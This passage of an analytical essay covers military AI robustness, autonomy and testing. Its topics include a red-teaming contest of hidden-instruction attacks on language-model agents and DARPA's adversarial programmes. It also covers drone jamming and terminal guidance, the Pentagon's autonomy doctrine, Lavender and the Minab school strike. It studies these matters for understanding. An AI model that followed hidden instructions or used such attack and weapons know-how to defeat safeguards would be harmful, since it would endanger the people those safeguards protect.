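If larger models were more robust, an army could get robustness just by buying the most capable one. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found some support for this in tests of 36 vision models. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the attacks' success rate by 13.4 per cent on average, and a tenfold increase in training data reduced it by 3.2 per cent. But the attacks were changes such as random noise, masked areas and altered style, so the tests mostly measured how the models coped with changed conditions, which is easier than coping with an opponent who picks the worst change. Some models trained on smaller, carefully chosen datasets were also more robust than models trained on much larger ones.

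The hidden-instruction contest was less encouraging. Models with better scores on a test of scientific reasoning were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against one model and 4.8 per cent against another with almost the same score. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models did resist better, so a developer's training methods may matter more than capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped to analyse the contest, also reported no uniform link between capability and resistance to attack in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

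Giving a model more computing time to work on each answer may help it resist attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in robustness from this, but only if the model has been trained to use the time to enforce its security rules. Without that training, models that did better on ordinary data were not necessarily better at resisting attacks. So capability brings some robustness against accidents, but an army that wants robustness against an enemy will probably have to develop it separately.

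### DARPA's two programmes

The Pentagon has paid for some of this work. DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019, when most defences worked only against particular attacks, according to DARPA's *GARD*. The programme's researchers published a test platform, a set of tools for attacking and defending models, and a dataset for studying stickers that fool object detectors. By March 2024 DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's main AI office. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 budget and nothing in 2025, because the work was ending.

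GARD did not settle how vulnerable real weapons are. When DARPA announced its successor programme, SABER, in March 2025, researchers had tried most attacks only in laboratories, with full access to the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Dust, distance or the camera angle might stop a sticker from fooling the model, so the danger could be smaller than laboratory results suggest. It could also be larger, because an enemy can combine several attacks. DARPA's *SABER* says that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

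SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military systems in realistic exercises. The team plans to spend nine months on unmanned ground vehicles and then repeat the exercises with drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, told the magazine that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also attack the sensors, the data and the links between them. In February 2026 DARPA gave the defence company BAE Systems $3.9 million to develop techniques for the red team, including electronic warfare such as radio jamming, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

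These programmes are good evidence that an armed force will spend money on robustness before a disaster. The Navy, by contrast, did not act on the Gettysburg's identification faults until a missile hit a jet. But the sums are small, and no one has to use the results of the research. SABER is a two-year programme to examine systems that could enter service within one to three years, so troops may be using some of them before the red team has finished.

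### When robustness protects bystanders

An army that makes its weapons harder to fool will sometimes protect civilians as well. On 8 April 1999 Haun received a radar report of a 50-vehicle convoy west of Pristina. He flew over and found a column of refugees. Soon afterwards, with help from a drone's camera, he found Serbian armoured vehicles nearby and destroyed a self-propelled gun. Radar could count the vehicles but could not show who was in them. Software that reliably told refugees from soldiers would have spared the refugees and left the missile available to use against the gun.

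The Serbian army's next adaptation brought the two aims into conflict. Its troops took civilian cars, which NATO pilots were not allowed to attack, and drove them from village to village to force people out. Suppose 1,000 civilian cars were on the roads and soldiers were in 50 of them. Software that recognised 80 per cent of the soldiers' cars and mistook 5 per cent of the others for soldiers' cars would direct attacks on 40 carloads of soldiers and about 48 of civilians. It would be more robust against the disguise than NATO's rule, under which pilots attacked none of the cars. A commander who ignored civilian deaths would therefore prefer the software.

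NATO's rule also harmed civilians, because the soldiers it spared were emptying villages. Testing the software's robustness would not show which policy harmed fewer people, because it would measure only how well the software found soldiers.

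## Jamming, speed and the move toward autonomous weapons

An opponent who can't fool a drone's camera can try to jam its radio link to the pilot. A person usually needs such a link to control a weapon in flight. The fighting in Ukraine has put weapons that depend on radio or satellite signals at a disadvantage, but not human control in general. Armies have replaced those signals in several ways, some of which leave the pilot in control until impact.

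### How jamming stops a weapon

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot steers by radio while wearing goggles that show live video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out both the pilot's commands and the video signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how jamming and terrain disrupt drone signals. Russian troops put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each protecting a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and larger stations disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones as well. Even without jamming, a hill or a building can block the signal.

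Satellite-guided weapons fail differently. Before firing an Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, the crew enters the target's coordinates. In flight, the shell tracks its motion with sensors and uses GPS signals to correct its estimate of its position, as Kyiv Post explains. Jamming can drown out those signals, and spoofing can give the shell a false position. Because nobody steers the shell after it is fired, either kind of interference reduces its accuracy without taking control away from the army.

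Terminal guidance lets an FPV drone fly the last stretch to its target without its pilot. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target in an enlarged part of the picture and locks on to it, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. The pilot can make small corrections while the radio works, but the attack continues without it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar module with its own camera and computer for $50 to $100.

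At 60 km/h, a drone crosses the last 250 metres in 15 seconds. A truck travelling at 40 km/h moves about 170 metres in that time, so a drone that held its course would miss. Manufacturers told Bondar that the VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Pilots told Bondar that they expected a guided drone to hit a tank, but not necessarily its weakest point.

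### Following a target and choosing one

A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has picked is not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, because a person selected the target. Russian developers similarly say their Tyuvik attack drone can strike by itself once an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

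Software that chooses its own target has many more chances to be wrong. Suppose a drone searches a road and attacks the first vehicle that it classifies as military. If its software misclassifies 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and 100 of them pass before the first military one, there is a 63 per cent chance that it attacks one of them. When a pilot chooses the target, the software doesn't have to classify those 100 vehicles, though the pilot may misjudge some of them.

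The equipment for the two tasks can be nearly the same. ZIR, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, detects targets automatically and locks on to them from a kilometre away. It can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry, which could help it spare civilians or attack them, depending on its instructions. Its makers want to build a drone that finds and attacks targets independently. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* (2026) states that a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. An army could change this policy with little new hardware.

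Letting a drone follow a chosen target also takes away some of the pilot's control. Once the link is gone, he can't call off the attack if an ambulance drives up. At 60 km/h, that period lasts about 18 seconds if the drone locks on at 300 metres, and two minutes if it locks on at 2 kilometres, which Bondar reports is possible in good conditions. When engineers extend the lock-on range to defeat bigger jammers, they lengthen the time in which nobody can correct a mistake.

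### Losses and hit rates

In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the best-known figure on drone losses, about 10,000 Ukrainian drones a month. It came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers, according to the trade website UAS Vision, and includes drones lost to causes other than jamming. RUSI's researchers wrote that Russian interference with navigation was "contributing to" the losses, in a passage quoted in The EurAsian Times' *Russia ‘Smashing’ 330 Ukrainian UAVs Per Day*. Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* attributes the losses to electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons together. The figure is also out of date. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones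 a month in 2025.

The evidence on satellite-guided shells is better because Ukrainian observers watched where they landed. Confidential Ukrainian assessments, described in a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, found that more than half of Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023 and fewer than 10 per cent did several months later. The assessments blamed Russian GPS jamming, but cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that many of those went unobserved. The New York Times, which also saw one of the two Ukrainian reports, likewise reported that the weapons worked well until Russian forces adapted (The Japan Times, 2024).

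An army with several kinds of weapon can stop using an unreliable one within weeks. Ukrainian gunners gave up on the Excalibur, which also took longer to prepare than an ordinary shell. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of another weapon that troops in a desperate fight will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside". American submariners in 1942 couldn't do that with the Mark 14 torpedo, because they had few alternatives.

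Other guided weapons resisted jamming better without using software to choose targets. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39 small bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which matches the terrain below to a stored map. Some guided shells that didn't use GPS also became less effective, and nobody has explained why, so jamming may not account for all of the Excalibur's decline.

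Bondar is the usual source on terminal guidance. She reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent, and interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. She does not report a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. Her summary that strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed understates her own ranges, which imply that they became three and a half to eight times more likely to succeed.

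The gain from guidance software depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots told Bondar that they succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance, so the software might roughly double their success rate. *Teaching Humans in the Loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. Even with guidance, someone still has to find the target and get the drone near it.

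Even a much smaller gain would justify buying the module. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. At a success rate of 15 per cent, each hit costs about $2,300 in drones. A $100 module raises the price to $450, so the cost per hit falls if the guided drone succeeds more than about 19 per cent of the time. For a skilled pilot who already succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the guided drone would have to succeed more than about 51 per cent to lower the cost per hit.

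Figures from 2026 show that the technology has spread, but give less evidence of how well it works. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision in use, and wants them on every front-line drone. The drone maker SkyFall claims dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall, according to a newspaper report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026). Analysts counted 130 strikes by intermediate-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, RSIS (2026) reports. Many of these drones, such as the American-designed Hornet, home in on their targets semi-autonomously, so the doubt about moving trucks may be out of date. But counts of successful strikes leave out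 the misses, and no independently measured hit rate for 2026 appears to be public.

### The drone on a cable

A fibre-optic drone has a human pilot, but a glass thread carries the commands and video instead of radio. The thread is about as thick as a human hair and unwinds from the drone as it flies. Jammers cannot affect the signal, so the pilot can watch the target and steer until impact. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert, first documented a Russian one in March 2024, and Molloy writes that Ukrainians had copied it a week later.

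In January 2026 such drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of Russian attempts to reach 65. The spool leaves less capacity for explosives and makes the drone less agile. If the fibre is as thick as ordinary telecommunications fibre, a quarter of a millimetre with its coating, it weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre. A 20-kilometre length would then weigh about 1.4 kilograms and a 50-kilometre length about 3.5, without the spool.

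The cable also snags. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, drone pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could see the drones coming and bring them down with shotguns. But a cable works in basements, tunnels and stairwells, where a radio-controlled drone soon loses its signal.

Cost has become a serious drawback. A 50-kilometre spool used to cost around $300 and now costs around $2,500, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). A $350 drone with that spool therefore costs about $2,850, more than six times as much as one with a terminal guidance module. Both sides buy most of their cable from China, but Russia relies on it more heavily, so the increase has hurt Russian units more.

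An army can also combine the two kinds of drone. One soldier told Molloy that his unit often sends a drone to destroy the jamming station, then follows with ordinary FPV drones. Other units keep their radio links by changing frequency. Ukrainian and Russian drones worked mainly on two frequency bands in 2023, but by 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, a wider range than the available jammers could cover. Satellite internet is another option, but access can be cut off without jamming, as happened to Russian forces using Starlink, the American service.

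Jamming makes human control harder, and more so as distance grows, but it does not by itself force an army to give up that control. For a fight in a village, a short cable may be the best choice. A cable is impractical for a strike 1,000 kilometres away, but even then the drone need not choose its own target. Ukraine's long-range drones compare roads and rivers seen by the camera with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, told Bondar that for each mission he received a plan of 15 to 20 pages, prepared by people who had already chosen the target.

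### When people are too slow

Speed could be a stronger reason for autonomy than jamming, since even a perfect link doesn't help a person who has no time to use it. The speed that matters here is operational tempo, which is how fast a force senses, decides and acts compared with its opponent. Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that advantage will go to the side that can process information, command forces and strike faster and at greater scale (Kasapoglu calls this "hyperwar").

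The argument is most convincing for defence against a salvo, in which many weapons arrive together. Suppose a ship detects 20 missiles 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 50 seconds, so an operator who needs ten seconds to judge each one can approve only five shots, which leaves 15 missiles. If the attackers are drones flying at 50 metres a second, the operator has five minutes, which is enough to judge all 20 but not a swarm of more than 30.

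Ukraine has shown that human operators can be effective against slow drones. Russia launched 1,567 drones on 13 and 14 May 2026, and the Ukrainian Air Force reported that defenders shot down or suppressed 1,473 of them (94 per cent). Beskrestnov, now an adviser to the defence minister, credited interceptor drones with about 30 per cent. If SkyFall's figures are typical, people steered nearly all the interceptors without AI. But soldiers have only seconds to react to an FPV drone, and Ukraine now has robot vehicles whose machine guns use AI to spot such drones quickly.

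Paul Scharre thinks that competition could eventually push people out of decisions in attack as well. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he repeated a question from Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, about how the United States would respond if rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre compares this to share trading, where algorithms act in milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but nobody can halt a war in the same way, so he fears a "flash war" that escalates before anyone understands it.

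The formula for military value partly answers Work's question. It measures the average value of one decision, so a force multiplies that value by the number of decisions it makes. Suppose two forces each have a capability of 100. The fast one makes three decisions an hour with a reliability of 0.6, and the slow one makes one an hour with a reliability of 0.9.

| Harm from a failure (h) | Fast force, value per decision | Fast force, value per hour | Slow force, value per hour |
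|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 120 | 85 |
| 2 | −20 | −60 | 70 |

The fast force wins despite its worse decisions if failures do little harm, but its speed makes it lose sooner if they do a lot. Quick but bad decisions may therefore be good enough for a gun that shoots at small drones over open fields and disastrous for an air-defence battery surrounded by its own side's jets.

Scharre expects such a change over "the next several decades", and pointed out that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and did not work together. Countries have had automatic modes for air and missile defence since at least the 1980s but have rarely used them in combat. He also thinks armies can choose how to use the technology, and that people will probably remain useful even if AI becomes better at many decisions. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, expects autonomous weapons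 to transform the battlefield much sooner, by 2027.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine in April 2026 with a new chapter on the future, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The chapter warns that faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". AI is meant to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

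If AI initiated actions while people monitored, as the doctrine foresees, actions that staff were too busy to examine would go ahead instead of waiting. Suppose software proposes 60 actions an hour and an officer can examine ten. If the officer must start each action, ten go ahead and 50 wait. If the software starts them and the officer can only intervene, all 60 go ahead, 50 of them without scrutiny, and the officer could still truthfully claim to be monitoring the system.

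The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for what their forces do. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revisions to a multiyear review that drew on exercises and wargames. It is unclear whether the war with Iran influenced them.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". On the day of Bloomberg's report, the department also announced a network of AI agents for managing battles and choosing targets. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would keep human judgement central. These statements are compatible with the doctrine because they describe current practice and plans, while the chapter deals with possible future systems. But they leave officials to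 decide which decisions are critical, and a commander under attack may want to treat few of them that way.

The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, partly because the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintained that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. American forces used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran.

### When reliability and control diverge

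Autonomy makes a weapon more reliable when the link to its operator fails more often than the software does. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits the target 80 per cent of the time, and terminal guidance hits it 70 per cent of the time, with or without a link. The pilot does better as long as the link survives on more than 87.5 per cent of flights. If jamming leaves the link working on only 30 per cent of flights, 1,000 piloted drones score 240 hits and 1,000 with terminal guidance score 700.

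But the pilots of 700 of those guided drones can no longer call off the attack. If 2 per cent of these drones have locked on to the wrong thing and their pilots would have noticed in time, that makes 14 mistaken attacks, of which about ten will hit. Without guidance, these drones would probably have crashed or missed. An army that cares mainly about destroying tanks will readily accept this trade-off, and most of the harm may fall on people outside the army.

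Engineers could program a guided drone to abandon its attack whenever it loses contact. This would restore some control, but the enemy could then stop every attack with a jammer. A radio command to stop has a similar weakness if an enemy learns to block or imitate it. For a weapon that has to fight through jamming, the most reliable limits are those stored on board before launch, such as a permitted area, a mission end time and a type of target.

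Those limits also depend on reliable equipment. A drone that receives a false satellite position may leave its permitted area while its software still places it inside. Camera-based navigation would help it both find its way and stay within its limits, so here the same autonomous function improves reliability and control. A commander still has to set the limits before launch and can't change them if refugees enter the area after the link is lost.

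## Fielding untested systems in wartime

Whether an army should wait for a weapon to pass its tests depends on how long the war will last and how quickly soldiers would find the faults themselves. The army doesn't know either in advance, but simple arithmetic shows how much each matters.

### When waiting pays

Suppose an army can field a system now that is worth 40 a month, or test it for T months and then field a version worth 85. (The formula for military value gives these figures for a capability of 100 at reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, with h at 0.5.) If the early version never improves, it yields 40D over a war of D months, while waiting yields 85(D − T). Waiting is better when

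D > 85T/45, or about 1.9T

A six-month test programme therefore pays off only in a war that lasts longer than about 11 months.

Now suppose that use in combat brings the early version up to 85 after L months. Until then the army gives up 45 a month compared with having the good version, whereas an army that waits gives up the full 85. If the war outlasts both periods, fielding first wins while

L < 85T/45, or about 1.9T

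So soldiers can take almost twice as long as testers to remove the faults and still be better off. If the system improves steadily over the L months instead of all at once, they can take nearly four times as long.

| Choice in a 24-month war, with T = 6 | Total value |
|---|---|
| Wait six months, then field at 85 | 1,530 |
| Field now at 40, no improvement | 960 |
| Field now at 40, reach 85 after 6 months | 1,770 |
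| Field now at 40, reach 85 after 12 months | 1,500 |
| Field now at −20, reach 85 after 6 months | 1,410 |
| Field now at 40, reach only 60 after 6 months because the enemy has adapted | 1,320 |

The last two rows show how the case for speed can fail. For example, an air-defence battery with h = 2 and a reliability of 0.6 is worth −20. Fielding it first makes sense only if L is below about 0.8T, so soldiers would have to find its faults faster than testers would.

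In the bottom row, the enemy had six months to study the early version while it was still doing little damage. The comparison is a bit unfair to early fielding, since the enemy would eventually adapt to the tested version too. But a force that reveals a new method of attack with a few poor weapons may waste the surprise.

The sums also let a good month make up for a bad one, which is wrong if the bad month includes a massacre or a clash that brings another country into the war. Waiting can also do irreversible damage, because a system due in the seventh month comes too late for a country that loses its capital in the second.

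### How Ukrainian units choose their drones

Two years ago, Ukrainian units mostly took the drones their superiors allocated. More than 500 units can now choose their own on DOT-Chain Defence, a state marketplace that opened with 12 brigades in July 2025, according to LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026), an interview with the official who runs it. Drones make up 84 per cent of orders. Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the marketplace had 1,800 items and units had ordered more than $2 billion worth of equipment.

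Units can also earn points for hits that pilots prove with video, and spend them on a site called Brave1 Market. In the summer of 2025, a tank was worth eight points and an enemy drone pilot 25, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Censor.NET's *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026) reports that units ordered more than 590,000 drones through the site in the first nine months of 2026. Manufacturers can see how many missions their products have flown and which units use them most.

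Ukrainian units that spend their own money on Brave1 Market can buy products that the defence ministry has not yet codified (approved for supply to the armed forces), according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military*. A Brave1 official told UNITED24 Media that some equipment proves effective at the front before the paperwork is complete.

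Soldiers then do much of the testing. They rate drones from one to five on DOT-Chain Defence and can comment on build quality and resistance to interference, according to ArmyInform's *From now on, servicemembers can leave ratings and reviews for drones* (2025). Their results also influence what the state buys for everyone. Under a newer method, the General Staff lists only the technical characteristics it needs, and a ranking based on combat data determines which models meet the order, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026).

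Delivery times give a rough idea of L. LB.ua reports that a drone in stock takes a median of eight days to reach the unit, and one built to order takes 37. If a drone fails on 40 per cent of flights and its maker removes a third of the remaining failures with every new batch, it will fail on 8 per cent after four batches, or about five months at 37 days each. By the break-even rule, fielding that drone at once is better than any test programme longer than about two and a half months.

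The ranking is an imperfect guide to quality. Skilled pilots succeed far more often than others, so a drone that the best units favour will rank higher even if it is no better than its rivals. The data on which units use each drone would let analysts correct for this. A change in buying policy could do more damage. LB.ua reports that the defence ministry is moving purchases to tenders decided mainly on lowest price. A manufacturer gains little from better quality control if a cheaper competitor wins anyway.

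Failure remains common. In February 2025 RUSI, a British think tank, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones did not reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew them for Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks that year that 43 per cent of his unit's sorties ended in a hit. The rate was between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the unit had to decline because of weather, jamming or technical trouble. Ukrainian units keep buying the drones because a failed one costs a few hundred dollars and seldom hurts anyone.

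### Drones that passed at home

After a competition, the US Army chose a small reconnaissance drone from the Californian company Skydio for its platoons in 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that Russian jamming had sent Skydio drones off course in Ukraine. The company's chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted that they had not been very successful at the front. Skydio later built a model with a radio that could change frequency.

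The Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril says failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

Both cases help the argument for speed, because they cast doubt on the assumption that T months of testing will produce a system worth 85. If testers at home don't reproduce the enemy's jamming, they may approve a system worth only 60. Waiting is then better only if the war lasts longer than 3T. However, the cases are also a good argument for better tests, because Russian jamming was well known by 2023 and a test range can include jammers.

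### Replicator

The United States tried to copy some of Ukraine's speed in fielding weapons, though it was not fighting a comparable war. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of drones in two years to offset China's greater numbers of ships and missiles. The drones were to be "attritable", or cheap enough that a force could accept losing them. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for the programme over three budget years.

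The Replicator initiative had fielded only hundreds of systems by its deadline, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). According to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025), T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of the programme, said that thousands more were on contract when he left in the summer of 2025. The exact number is classified. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that the programme's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys such systems.

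Excessive testing does not seem to have been the main cause of the shortfall. Responsible Statecraft cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, unfinished when officials picked them, or too expensive or slow to manufacture in quantity. *Is Replicator Replicable* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a study by three Harvard students based on 29 interviews, lists greater tolerance of risk among the things that helped the programme, and the state of test ranges and simulators among its difficulties.

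A test of self-driving boats went badly wrong in June 2025, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that appears in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support vessels were towing the boats out of a Californian harbour with their autonomy software off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that released its safety lock, and the software came on. It had instructions to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was still tied to the vessel towing it. The boat sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, whose captain had no means of taking control. He was thrown into the water, but another crew rescued him within three minutes and he was not seriously hurt.

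At least at first, the software was following a sensible rule in a situation nobody had planned for. Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats show clearly which mode they were in. The Pentagon also paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied the software, according to a Reuters report in Dawn on accidents in the Navy's drone-boat tests. L3Harris stands behind the product's safety and told Manson that the operator was not its employee.

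The accident is a strong argument for testing before use. It capsized a boat and led to a cheap repair, but the same mistake with an armed boat in a crowded anchorage could have killed a crew. Replicator's managers were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on a drone boat, and they could wait because the United States was not at war with China. In peacetime, an early version can at best deter an enemy, so the 40 a month that an army gives up by waiting is mostly hypothetical, although war could break out before testing ends.

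The Pentagon has since moved closer to Ukraine's method for small drones. Its Drone Dominance programme has $1 billion to buy about 340,000 of them over two years through competitions called gauntlets. Over three gauntlets, the number of suppliers is to fall from 12 to five and the price from $5,000 to $2,300 a drone, while the order grows from 30,000 to 150,000 drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

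### Lavender in Gaza

Software that helps an army decide whom or what to attack is harder to correct through use. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct, after which the army authorised wide use of the lists. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

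The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine every target independently.

If the officers were right and the error rate held for the whole list, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people. By the officers' account, the army tested the program, and the test was large enough to be informative. A sample of 300 names with 10 per cent errors would put the true rate between roughly 7 and 14 per cent. But the checkers could compare the names only with other intelligence, which might contain the same mistakes. A sample also could not settle whether one error in ten was acceptable when each error could get someone killed.

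The 20-second check would have caught almost none of those errors, because it tested whether the target was a man, not whether he was a militant. Later strikes would not necessarily expose the mistake either, since a bomb can hit the man it was aimed at whether or not he was a militant.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon opened an inquiry, but officials planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The best account of the inquiry's findings comes from officials who took part and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los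 Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military seven years later.

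American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to draw up targets for the war. Maven did in several minutes much of the work of listing proposed targets, which had once taken staff hours. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hegseth's staff cuts had also reduced the civilian-protection team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

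The officials named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with the old intelligence, the compressed schedule and the staff cuts. Some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says humans kept final authority over what to attack.

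An officer working entirely by hand from the same database would have started with the same false entry, so it would be wrong to say that AI caused the strike. He might have spotted the soccer pitch if he had spent an hour studying the site. The officials could not say whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised doubts.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike the same day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In its view, the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The Pentagon has declined to comment on the mission's report.

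Wartime use did eventually lead to a correction. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Several targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps, NDTV reports. Both ideas could have been thought of before the war. The wider lessons have been slower to emerge. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

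### Why drones get fixed faster than target lists

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that a Ukrainian drone developer said Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But an army can detect a lost signal much more easily than a wrongly chosen target. When an FPV drone loses its signal, the pilot's screen goes blank, and the unit can try another model next week. At Minab, both missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, so a damage assessment limited to whether the building was destroyed would have recorded a success.

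Suppose software helps to select 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. If journalists or investigators discover one mistake in ten, the army learns of two and may conclude that its targeting is 99.8 per cent accurate, when the true figure is 98 per cent. A commander who believes this has little reason to slow down. The mistakes that are discovered are probably the ones that kill many people in places reporters can reach, so small errors in remote areas could continue for the whole war. In the break-even calculation, L may then have no upper limit, and the early version may have a negative value once deaths are included.

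Ukraine's points system rewards verified strikes, so it helps identify drones that hit what their pilots aim at. It is much less useful for finding out whether the pilots aimed at the right people.

Urgency therefore justifies fielding a cheap drone with known faults much more easily than fielding targeting software on the same evidence. Targeting software doesn't always need years of trials, though. Before the Iran war, officials could have put 50 outdated entries, such as old barracks that are now clinics, into a practice target list and counted how many staff and software missed. If together they had caught all 50, their true miss rate for such entries would probably have been below 6 per cent. Such a drill might take a week, and by the break-even rule a week's delay is worth it unless soldiers would correct the fault within about two weeks of use. The drill would have to run at the pace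 of a real campaign, because staff who catch every bad entry in a quiet week may miss several when they have to approve 1,000 targets in a day.

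## Military AI principles and the testing behind them

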